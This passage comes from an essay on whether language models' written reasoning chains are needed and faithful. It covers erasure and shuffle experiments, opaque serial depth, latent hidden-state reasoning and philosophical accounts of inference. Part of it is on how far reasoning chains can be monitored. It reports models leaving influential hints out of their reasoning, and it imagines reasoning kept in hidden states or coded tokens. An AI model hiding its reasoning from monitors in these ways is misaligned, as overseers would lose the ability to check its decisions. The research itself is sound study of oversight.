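Nobody knows the ceiling for most problems people care about. He and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They used Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. After changing the chain, they closed the model's reasoning section, supplied the words "Final Answer", and prevented the model from resuming its reasoning.

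Replacing the reasoning chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, the only model tested on AIME, dropped 82 points on the 2024 exam and 69 on the 2025 exam. Without their chains, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most.

Replacing several thousand tokens of a model's reasoning with dots gives it an unusual input, which might account for part of the loss. He et al. tried four replacements: filler, random tokens, the question repeated, and nothing. The results were within 11 points of each other, so the loss didn't depend on one odd replacement. Models can also sometimes answer correctly when forced to answer after filler. Qwen3-32B scored 97% this way on the shortest counting problems. But all four conditions made models that were trained to reason at length answer immediately.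 Training them to answer directly might recover some of the loss, as it did for GPT-2's multiplication.

The losses therefore show that these models, used in this way, need the content of their chains, but not that competition mathematics is serial in any of the three senses.

#### Cutting the chain short

Truncation keeps the first part of the chain and removes the rest. He and colleagues also recorded how often the part they kept already contained the correct answer. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME paper:

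| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers | Kept part contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The values in the two columns rise together. The model seems to have seldom solved a problem without writing out the remaining steps, even when it was three-quarters of the way through, and to have answered correctly mainly when it could copy the answer from the steps already written. If the answer had been fixed at the start and the chain had no effect on it, cutting the chain short should have had little effect on accuracy.

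Some matches could be accidental, because the researchers counted any appearance of the answer in the text, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table also gives only totals, which could agree even if the model solved some problems where the answer hadn't appeared.

#### Shuffling the chain

Putting the sentences of the chain in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The shuffle came after the model had finished writing, so this result doesn't show that the order of the reasoning didn't matter. By then the serial work was over, and the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Similarly, if someone cut a finished chain for the cup problem into strips and mixed them up, a strip reading "final order: 5 4 2 1 3" would still give the answer, even though the writer had to write the steps in order.

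Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain, 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. According to He and colleagues, recovering the answer would require putting the tokens back in order, which is serial work, but they don't prove this. A simpler explanation is that once the tokens are shuffled, nothing around the answer marks it as the answer.

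The researchers themselves say that we can learn nothing about the chain from a drop in accuracy after shuffling. They prove that two transformers can write exactly the same chains, all leading to the right answer, yet react to shuffling in opposite ways. Both of their hand-built models repeat the final result many times at the end of the chain. One answers with the most frequent token, so shuffling does not affect it. The other first checks whether the chain is in order and, if it isn't, gives a fixed answer that is nearly always wrong. On A5 with the tokens shuffled, the first model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the second's fell to between 1.5% and 1.8%.

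If a model still answers accurately after any of these changes, the answer must have been available from what was left. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. After truncation or shuffling, it may reflect only how the model reads damaged text. After erasing, it shows that the model needed the content to answer under those conditions. Only a known upper limit on accuracy without the content can show that every other model would need it too.

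He and colleagues repeated the tests on 22 versions of Qwen3 given further reinforcement learning, some rewarded for correct answers and some at random. The pattern was much the same in 19 of them. The researchers excluded the other three, whose answers didn't depend on the chain at all. Two of these got at most 2% of problems right and the third got 32.5%, and the correct answer never appeared in any of their chains, so the extra training had probably damaged them.

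### Earlier tests on ordinary questions

Researchers began removing and corrupting reasoning chains well before they had a ceiling to compare the results with. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains averaged four sentences.

On more than 60% of algebra word problems, the model gave a different answer with the chain than without it. For school science questions, the figure was less than 10%. On the easiest of these, the model got 96% right with or without a chain, so a single pass was evidently enough for nearly all of them.

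The researchers also inserted mistakes into the chain. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had to find the percentage of the whole population that owned at least four, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the altered step, even though the problem needs only one multiplication.

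A chain can affect a model's answers without improving them. The model relied on its chain more for a set of logic questions than for any other set except algebra, yet its accuracy with the chain rose only from 42% to 43%. Larger models also relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, presumably because the largest could work out more in one pass.

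These results come from 2023 models, and later models trained to reason write far longer chains. Lanham and colleagues also point out that they had no independent way to know how the model really reached its answers. They could rule out particular ways a chain could mislead, but they couldn't confirm that it was accurate.

### Needed, but not the whole story

A chain is *faithful* if it correctly represents how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by asking a question with and without a hint, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". When the hint changes the model's answer to B, they check whether the chain mentions the hint.

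A model's written reasoning often doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

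The figures depend heavily on the method. Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The figures also depend on whether one reads the reasoning or the answer shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 similar cases. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither text.

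Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They took chains that didn't mention the professor's remark, though the models had seen it before writing them, and attached these chains to the same question without the remark. The models then gave the professor's answer a higher probability, so the hint had influenced the answer through the reasoning they wrote. The effect was statistically significant in all nine combinations of three small models and three sets of questions.

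Their other main argument is weaker. The more chains they had a model write for the same question, the more likely it was that at least one mentioned the professor. After 16 attempts, the chance was close to 90% for one model but still below 50% for the other two small models. They take this as a sign that the models leave the hint out for brevity. That may be so, but it's little help to someone who has only one chain to read. Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions of a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions.

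These findings are compatible with He and colleagues' theorems, because a model can need a chain that doesn't fully describe its reasons. The model can read the whole prompt in the pass that produces each token, so a passing remark can influence that token without any further written steps. Suppose a long list of shuffles comes with a note that, in the professor's opinion, the cups end up at 2 1 3 4 5. A model could follow the list correctly until three shuffles from the end, then write a wrong order from which the remaining shuffles lead to 2 1 3 4 5. One pass is deep enough to work out that order. The model would need each line before the mistake to continue the list and the lines after it to reach the professor's answer, but none of these lines would mention the professor.

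The theorems limit where such an influence could enter. If the mistake came a thousand shuffles before the end, the model would have to work backwards through all of them to choose it, and a single pass can't be relied on for that. The chain has to include the long sequence of dependent results, but it can leave out influences that take little serial work to act on.

Written steps can also be accurate without being needed. A model that has already added two small numbers in one pass may still write out the sum correctly, and the written version may match what it did. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning that comes after the answer isn't necessarily unfaithful.

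## Serial computation without readable steps

A model can also need written steps that can't be read as reasoning, such as the chain "1 1" that Li and colleagues' transformer writes for a small circuit. He and colleagues point out that none of their theorems requires a readable chain. The proofs require only that a result from the top layer return to the bottom layer. In an ordinary transformer, a written token is the only way to do that, but the token's role in the model's computation can differ from its meaning to a reader. Other designs send the result back without writing it down.

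### How much work fits between two tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. They treat the model as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that produces the same outputs as the model. If written tokens count as readable, every token ends a path, so the depth measures only the computation between one token and the next.

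Their simplest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That makes a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four incoming numbers by weights, all at once (1). It adds the four products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and again replaces a negative result with zero (1). That makes 4.
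- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9. The network performs 47 operations altogether, but most of them can happen at the same time.

The same method gives much larger numbers for real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply it to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They calculate a depth of at most 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter version, which has 26 layers, and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, which has 62. These figures are for the longest texts the models accept, but doubling the text length adds only 8 to the smaller model's depth and 20 to the larger one's.

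The figure of 4,490 counts operations, not the reasoning steps that Gemma can take without writing them down. In a typical layer of the small model, the longest path has 169 operations, and 82 of them belong to normalisation, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a convenient range. Adding up a list of 1,152 numbers is hardly 11 reasoning steps, but it counts as 11 operations because the additions happen in 11 rounds.

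The figures are also only upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is too hard, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of one circuit that works. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, lower the bound for the same one-billion-parameter model to 1,954 by letting a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so that several operations can merge into one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 5,728. The three figures for this model differ because each comes from a different way of counting depth.

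DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, is a more extreme case. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a long, repetitive rescaling procedure on just 16 numbers. This adds 12,200 to the model's depth, although the procedure has no learned weights and couldn't carry out hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

Available depth also doesn't show how much of that depth a model has learned to use. Qwen3-32B, which is larger than any Gemma 3 model, couldn't combine even four rotations in one pass.

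Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate formula

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values at each position and S is the length of the text. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only 4 per layer. Among open models, they find that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters in use for each token, so a model 16 times as large is about twice as deep. None that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Writing a longer chain doesn't raise the figure at all, since each new token starts the count again.

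### Dots

Filler tokens have content fixed in advance, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Pause tokens are similar, but developers add a special token to the vocabulary for the purpose. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) studied whether a model can use such tokens for hidden computation. A paper by He and colleagues cites their work as evidence that dots can reproduce some of the gains from a chain of thought.

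Dots can help because each one gives the model another position at which to run its layers. Suppose a model has to find out whether any three of 12 numbers add up to a multiple of 10. There are 220 ways to choose three, and the model can check each one without knowing the results for the others. With more positions, it can check more of them at once.

Tracking the cups is different, because a dot can't carry the order the model has worked out at its top layer back to the bottom one. The same dot would appear whatever the order was. A computer could process all the dots in the same forward pass as the question, because they are fixed in advance. He and colleagues conclude that filler and pause tokens add width but not depth, and can replace a chain only on tasks that a shallow circuit could already solve.

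Models don't easily learn to use dots either. Pfau and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of dots and reasoning chains whose steps depended on the problem. At input lengths of 12 and 14, the models did no better with dots than the baseline. At length 10, one model scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with nine-tenths of its dots removed, so it was barely using them.

Much larger models do use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that models at the scale of commercial systems carry out multi-step reasoning over dots or over counting sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The internal states at those positions held intermediate values that affected the answer, and an automatic procedure could recover these values without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. The model can carry out several dependent steps because it has many layers, and a lower layer's result at one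 dot can feed a higher layer at the next. The number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in a row.

A model might therefore fail without its dots, even though they are meaningless, because removing them leaves it fewer positions at which to compute. This differs from depending on a load-bearing step, where the model needs the information that the token carries.

### Passing on vectors instead of words

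A written token carries little information. Gemma 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits. At each position, the small model's top layer holds 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much. Several designs feed a model's top-layer numbers, its *hidden state*, back into the first layer. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay in the model's activations.

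In COCONUT, a design from Meta, the model's hidden state replaces the token as the input to the next pass. A model of this type could follow the cups by feeding its representation of 5 3 2 1 4 directly into the next pass, which would apply the third shuffle. After a thousand shuffles it would have run a thousand passes, each depending on the last, without writing anything down. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, its opaque serial depth would be a thousand times that of a single pass.

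Looped transformers run some or all of their layers several times before producing a token. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k. For example, Zhang and colleagues' looped model ran four layers twice to answer two-hop questions. According to He and colleagues, a fixed number of loops or latent steps doesn't overcome the limit on fixed-depth computation, since the whole procedure still has a fixed depth. To overcome it, the number of loops or latent steps has to grow with the input, as the number of written steps does.

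For such models, premise 3 of the argument is false. To solve long instances of the cup problem, a transformer must feed its results back, but it can do so without writing them.

#### A billion-parameter test

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token and feed the hidden state back into the model with it. The model uses the token to compute a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state, then multiplies each number by its value. The result becomes the input to the next pass. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

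An ordinary transformer can learn from every position in a text at once, because the correct tokens are already there. If each position also needs the finished hidden state of the one before, the model has to process the text in order, which makes training difficult. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the model two or three times, giving each position the hidden state that the position before it had on the previous run. They do this only in the last quarter of training.

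They trained models with one billion parameters, then trained them further to follow instructions. The scores below are percentages. On the coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion training tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion | Full-bandwidth model, 400 billion, feedback off | Same model, feedback on |
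|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 |

With the same weights, turning the feedback on raised the scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The comparison with the first column somewhat favors the new design, because the repeated runs made its training use as much compute as 600 billion ordinary tokens. Before instruction training, feedback did not consistently improve scores on MATH-500.

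Wang and colleagues also found that the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as one would expect if it no longer had to put some intermediate results into words. The effect was weaker after instruction training or when the prompt contained worked examples. They suspect that imitating solutions written token by token makes the model spell everything out again.

Wang and colleagues say that feedback doesn't increase the total serial depth of writing a text. An ordinary transformer that writes T tokens also runs T passes in sequence. Feedback adds a second, unreadable channel beside the readable one, but this isn't enough to conclude that the model reasons at length in silence.

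One measurement by Wang and colleagues suggests that the hidden states carried little long serial computation. They tried to reconstruct the model's internal states from the text alone for four solutions to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens. Three parallel runs over the text came within about 1.2% of the true states, and the reconstructed states gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Rounding left an error of about 1% even when they supplied the true hidden states. They present the reconstruction as a way to resume an interrupted request. But three runs should not have been enough to recover a long calculation that was in the hidden states and not in the text, so any long sequence of dependent results in these four solutions must have gone mostly through the tokens.

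That could change with different training. Three runs teach the model only how to use feedback over two tokens, and training did not reward it for leaving steps unwritten. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a similar design that passes the state of one of the higher layers to the next token.

It is not publicly known whether the leading commercial models use anything of this sort. Sheffield and colleagues note that the chains of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, are substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, and that some reports suggest it loops its layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra may well loop its layers a little, but it can't be feeding hidden states back through a whole chain, because that would multiply the depth by thousands.

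### Traces from the wrong maze

A model may write out its steps in a familiar notation without using their meaning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from random weights, so it had never seen human text.

The steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores a maze cell by cell, starting with the cells that look closest to the goal. A line of the trace might record that the algorithm added a cell to its list, with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance from the goal. Because A\* has exact rules, a program can check every line the model writes.

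Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes with the correct trace and route for each. For another model they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each maze came with a record of searching a different one, followed by its own correct route. A third model learned from routes alone. On new mazes of the same type, the results were:

| Training | Correct routes | Correct routes that followed a valid trace |
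|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | no trace |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0.0% |

On a second set of mazes, with walls placed at random, the model with swapped traces did better by a much wider margin, 89.1% to 56.2%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded solutions, it still did better than the model with correct traces on the first type of maze, 99.5% to 89.6%.

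A model trained on swapped traces can at best learn to write a plausible search of some maze. Its trace is unrelated to the maze in the question, so the route can't follow from it. The traces must help in some other way. They give the model thousands of extra positions to compute in, much as dots do, and they may teach it general facts about mazes, such as which cells are next to each other. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then rose as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that draws on the same experiments, suggests that the traces may just give the model a regular pattern to fit.

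These results are good evidence against the common inference that if a model does better when it writes steps, it is using their content. They don't show that models never use the content of their steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log n rounds are enough to determine whether a network contains a route, so the maze problem is much more parallel than it looks. The model also writes its route one move at a time and can read the earlier moves, which gives it further passes.

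Swapped traces couldn't work this way for the cups, because a chain copied from another list of shuffles doesn't contain the running order for this one. If the conjecture is right, a model that wrote such a chain would have to fail on long lists, just as it would if experimenters had erased its chain. The mazes show that tokens can help even when they are irrelevant to the problem, but the proofs about the cups show that on some problems the tokens must at least carry information about the problem.

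When models trained on correct traces solved mazes that called for longer traces than any in training, only about half of their correct routes followed a valid trace. One bad line among thousands of tokens made the whole trace invalid, though a trace with one error may still have been useful. Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect. On the mazes with random walls, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% while the share of correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the route, so training did not penalize inaccurate steps.

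### Words that come from human text

Unlike the maze models, language models are first trained on human writing, which Korbak and colleagues expect to ketheir words close to ordinary use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as their main reason for treating written chains of reasoning as readable, but add that the argument weakens as other training pressures grow. Reinforcement learning rewards a chain for being useful to the model, whether or not a person can follow it. They think this pressure is still weaker than that of the original training, but that a large increase could change that.

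The reply needs some experimental support, and the evidence is mixed. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their comparison using Qwen3 8B, which had ordinary pretraining, and report largely similar results. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what it had already learned.

Paraphrasing offers a more direct test, because rewording the steps would break a private code but should do no harm if the model uses only their ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues cite work in which rewording moderately lowered performance, partly because it removed hedging words. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model learned about as much from paraphrased chains as from the originals. That result doesn't establish that the chains' meaning was responsible, because the maze experiments showed that a model can gain a great deal even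 from traces about the wrong problem.

Sheffield and colleagues turn the point about human text into a formal criterion. They call the places where a model outputs its tokens *natural-language-rooted* if they meet three conditions:

- The model began by learning to imitate material that people can understand, and its outputs there started as samples of such material.
- Practically all the available tokens got their meaning from that training. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens fails this condition, and so does one that passes on hidden states.
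- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other type of data.

The last condition deals with a loophole. A developer could train one network to translate hidden states into long passages of English and another to translate the passages back, and put both between one pass and the next. The intermediate steps would look like prose but would only store numbers.

The criterion depends on where the tokens came from and how developers set the model up, and it doesn't require that anyone can still understand them. Sheffield and colleagues say that a chain that turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as rooted. They chose this so that companies could apply the measure before training a model, when nobody can yet know what its chains will look like.

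That is reasonable for their purpose, but it implies that rootedness can't determine what a step means. If ordinary reinforcement learning had gradually led a model to name the orders of the cups after birds, its tokens would still meet all three conditions. "Heron" would have its roots in texts about herons but would now stand for 5 3 2 1 4. A token is more likely to have its usual meaning if the model started from human language, but confirming that requires checking how the model uses the token now.

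### From a needed token to a premise

A thinker draws a conclusion from the content of a premise, so a token the model needs can count as a premise only if the model needs it for the information it carries. A dot that gives the model more room to compute isn't a premise, however badly the model performs without it, and neither is a line from the search of a different maze.

If the conjecture holds, the proofs establish that much for the chain as a whole on long lists of shuffles, but they don't show what any particular token stands for. One way to find out is to change a line and see how the model continues. If someone changes 5 3 2 1 4 to 5 3 2 4 1 and the next line correctly applies the third shuffle to the altered order, the model is treating the line as a record of where the cups are. Lanham and colleagues saw something like this when they altered a percentage in a chain and the model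 calculated with the new figure.

The bird names would pass this test too. If someone replaced "heron" with "wren", the model would continue from the order that "wren" stands for. The names would fail if someone replaced "wren" with "small brown bird", since the code depends on the exact word, but this doesn't obviously disqualify them. A person can keep track of the cups in a private shorthand and still reason from what it records. Whether an outsider can read the steps matters a great deal for supervising a model but seems to matter much less for whether the model has premises.

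If so, a hidden state that represented the order of the cups could serve the same purpose. The model could then infer from that state without writing anything, and ordinary transformers' need to write would reflect their architecture and reveal very little about inference.

A state can carry information without being a premise. A thermostat's sensor carries information about the room, and the ten-line program for tracking the cups stores their order perfectly, but neither uses that information as a premise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a related gap in models that produce a whole text at once and then revise it in rounds. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", a reader understands both drafts but doesn't know why the model changed the answer. A premise has to bear on the conclusion because of what it states, and the model has to accept it or at least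 suppose it for the sake of argument. Theories of content differ on what gives a state its meaning, and accounts of inference differ on whether the thinker must also see that the premise supports the conclusion.

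## Accounts on which inferring requires taking the premises as support

Suppose a model has written that five cups are in the order 3 2 1 4 5. It then reads that the last cup moves to the front, and it writes 5 3 2 1 4. Suppose also that both written lines mean what they appear to mean, and that the model needs the first to produce the second. On an influential view, the model has inferred the new order only if it also takes the old order and the move to support the new order, and writes the new order for that reason.

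### Frege's definition and the taking condition

The view goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Boghossian quotes his definition of inferring as making a judgment "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". People can infer from false premises, so Boghossian asks only that the thinker judge the premises to be true. People can also infer badly, and being "cognisant" of a justification suggests that there is one, so he asks only that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion. On his version, to infer q from p is to judge q because one takes the presumed truth of p to support q. The taking condition requires that every inference involve such taking and that the thinker draw the conclusion because of it.

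Boghossian's main reason is that one thought can cause another without any inference. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, and the spill leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. The man didn't infer the second belief from the first. The indirect causal route might explain why, so Boghossian adds a case in which one thought directly causes the other. Whenever a certain depressive thinks that he is having fun, he immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't inferring, because he doesn't take his own fun to be evidence of suffering.

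This matters for language models because all they do is produce tokens in response to earlier tokens. If regular causation were enough for inference, every token would be a conclusion, even when the model is reciting a nursery rhyme.

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends the condition on other grounds. Someone who draws a bad inference is responsible for it, and others can fairly call them hasty or biased, whereas misreading the emotion on a stranger's face is more like falling for a visual illusion. Valaris explains the difference by saying that an inference expresses the thinker's own view of what the evidence requires, while the reading of faces comes from a system whose workings are hidden from the person.

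The condition also explains some otherwise puzzling facts. A scientist won't mind hearing that her inference is strong but doesn't guarantee its conclusion, whereas a mathematician should mind. Boghossian thinks they differ in how they take their premises to bear on their conclusions. He also uses the condition to explain why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem does follow from the axioms, but an ordinary person can't see them as supporting it without going through the proof. He makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, to whom much more was obvious.

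This all concerns person-level reasoning, which Boghossian contrasts with what the philosopher John Broome calls mental jogging, in which a thinker runs through some premises and an automatic process supplies the rest. He accepts that jogging may be a good description of quick, unconscious processing. But he thinks that when a conclusion turns up in this way, a fully rational person has to ask whether to endorse it, and that answering means going over the reasoning consciously, with "no blind spots". So, on his view, the thinker must carry out at least some reasoning from beginning to end.

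### The Tortoise's demand

It is surprisingly hard to say what taking is. The obvious answer is that it is a further belief, namely that the premises support the conclusion. The trouble with this answer comes from a dialogue by the author of the Alice books. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has Achilles write three lines from a proof in geometry in his notebook:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
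- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. The Tortoise hasn't granted that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this, and he gladly does once Achilles has written it down as C.

Achilles now expects the Tortoise to accept Z. But the Tortoise points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still doubt that, if all three are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that conditional in the notebook as D. The Tortoise grants D but raises the same doubt about A, B, C and D, so Achilles adds E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

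The same thing happens to a thinker who infers by way of a belief about support. In the cup problem, such a thinker would have these beliefs:

- A: The order is 3 2 1 4 5.
- B: The last cup moves to the front.
- C: A and B support the claim that the order is now 5 3 2 1 4.
- Z: The order is now 5 3 2 1 4.

If C works as a premise, the thinker has really inferred Z from A, B and C. The taking condition then requires them to take A, B and C together to support Z, and for that they need a belief D about those three. If D is also a premise, they need another belief, E, and so on, so they never get to write down the new order.

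Blake-Turner (2020), in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, concludes from the regress only that taking the premises to support the conclusion can't always be one more premise. Thinkers may still take their premises as support, but anyone who holds that inferring requires this has to find another role for it.

Boghossian doubts that it helps to treat the belief that the premises support the conclusion as a background belief instead of a premise. What distinguishes a premise from a background belief is that the thinker bases the conclusion on it, and basing is what he is trying to explain. He also thinks that beliefs about support ask too much of some reasoners. In his example, a child playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks that the friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that the friend must be behind the hedge.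 The child is reasoning, but he may have no concept of one proposition supporting another.

### Following a rule

Boghossian proposes that taking premises as support consists in following a rule. Someone whose policy is to answer every email at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply, without needing a further belief that it is one. Likewise, someone who follows a rule for moving the last cup to the front treats the old order and the shuffle as reasons for the new order. The proposal also explains why people can reason about unfamiliar subjects. Boghossian can draw a conclusion from two premises about an exotic type of space-time because the argument has the same form as the one about rain and wet streets, even though he may know little about the concepts in the premises.

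But a rule is an abstract object, and can affect what someone does only through a state of mind that represents it. Suppose I know that the rule puts the last cup first, and I see that the last cup is number 5. When I conclude that 5 comes first, I am making an inference. If following a rule always requires an inference, and making an inference always requires following a rule, no one could begin to do either.

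Boghossian rejects the view that following a rule is merely being disposed to behave as the rule requires. A person's dispositions are finite, while a rule covers endlessly many cases. Also, the rule is supposed to explain why the person has the disposition, and a disposition can't explain itself. He also rejects explaining rule-following by unconscious mechanisms, because the reasoning would then no longer be the thinker's own. He concludes that we may have to accept rule-following as basic and give up hope of analysing it.

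This stops the regress but explains little. Blake-Turner objects that it only replaces one mystery with another, and that Boghossian never says where taking states come from. If they came from earlier inferences, a new regress would begin. Boghossian later wrote that the rain inference seems to involve no taking state, since the conclusion seems to come immediately and automatically. This is a large concession, because his original account relied on this example. For a practised person, moving one cup to the front is at least as automatic as the rain inference.

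Boghossian also holds that reasoning works on the contents of thoughts, not on the symbols that express them. If a model followed a rule such as "copy the last digit first, then the other four in order", it would be following a rule about digits, and we would still have to show that it was reasoning about cups.

### Taking as part of believing the conclusion

Valaris, in *Reasoning and Regress*, instead blames the regress on most philosophers' assumption that reasoning is a causal process, in which a belief counts as reasoned if it has the right history. If so, the belief that the conclusion follows can matter only as another cause, which in effect makes it another premise. Valaris suggests that this belief is part of what it is to believe the conclusion by reasoning, rather than a prior cause of believing the conclusion.

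*What Reasoning Might Be* explains how this could work. To believe a claim is to rule out ways the world might be in which the claim is false. To believe that q follows from p is to rule out ways in which p is true and q is false. Someone who already believes p has ruled out the ways in which p is false, so seeing that q follows rules out the remaining ways in which q is false, which is the same as coming to believe q.

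Suppose someone accepts that the order was 3 2 1 4 5 and that the last cup moved to the front, but hasn't yet worked out the result. The cups have 120 possible orders, and the premises allow only one. When the person sees that the other 119 can't be right, they both see that 5 3 2 1 4 follows and come to believe it. They don't need a separate belief C to get from the premises to the conclusion, so the Tortoise's regress doesn't start.

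Matthew Boyle, who comments on the paper, accepts the taking condition but doubts that the account explains it. Seeing that a claim excludes some possibility seems to require already grasping what follows from what, which the account was meant to explain. To see that 5 2 3 1 4 is wrong, for example, one has to work out where the cups went. Valaris replies that recognising what a claim excludes may be a basic capacity that belongs to understanding the claim, and no more a case of reasoning than recognising a face is. That seems fair for a single cup moved to the front, but it would be harder to accept for a shuffle that moves all five cups in a complicated way.

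Another commentator, Zoe Jenkin, objects with a case that sounds a lot like a language model. Two people know that Sally's pet is called Rover and that Sally's pet is a dog. One puts the facts together and concludes that Rover is a dog. The other never combines them, but comes to the same belief because the name makes her think of dogs. Both have ruled out the possibility that Rover isn't a dog, yet only one has inferred anything. Valaris answers that the taking condition still separates them, since it requires the thinker to believe the conclusion partly because the premises support it. He admits, though, that he has no worked-out account of how a thinker brings several premises together.

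Blake-Turner offers a closely related view. On his account, a thinker who draws a conclusion thereby represents the premises as supporting it, and so becomes committed to that support. Neither the drawing nor the representing causes the other, since representing the premises this way is part of drawing the conclusion. The commitment makes the thinker open to criticism if the premises turn out not to support the conclusion.

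### Doing without the condition

The philosopher Crispin Wright thinks it is a mistake to require that someone who infers take the premises to support the conclusion. In *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* (2013), he supposes that some state, conscious or not, registers this support, and asks what the content of that state could be.

The state of taking the premises as support might be general, covering what moving the last cup to the front does to any order. The thinker then has to recognise that 3 2 1 4 5 is a case of this and apply it, which is another inference. Or the state might be specific, covering only the fact that this order and this shuffle lead to 5 3 2 1 4. But people can handle an unlimited number of new cases, so they can't already have a specific state for each one. They would have to derive each specific state from something general, which is also an inference.

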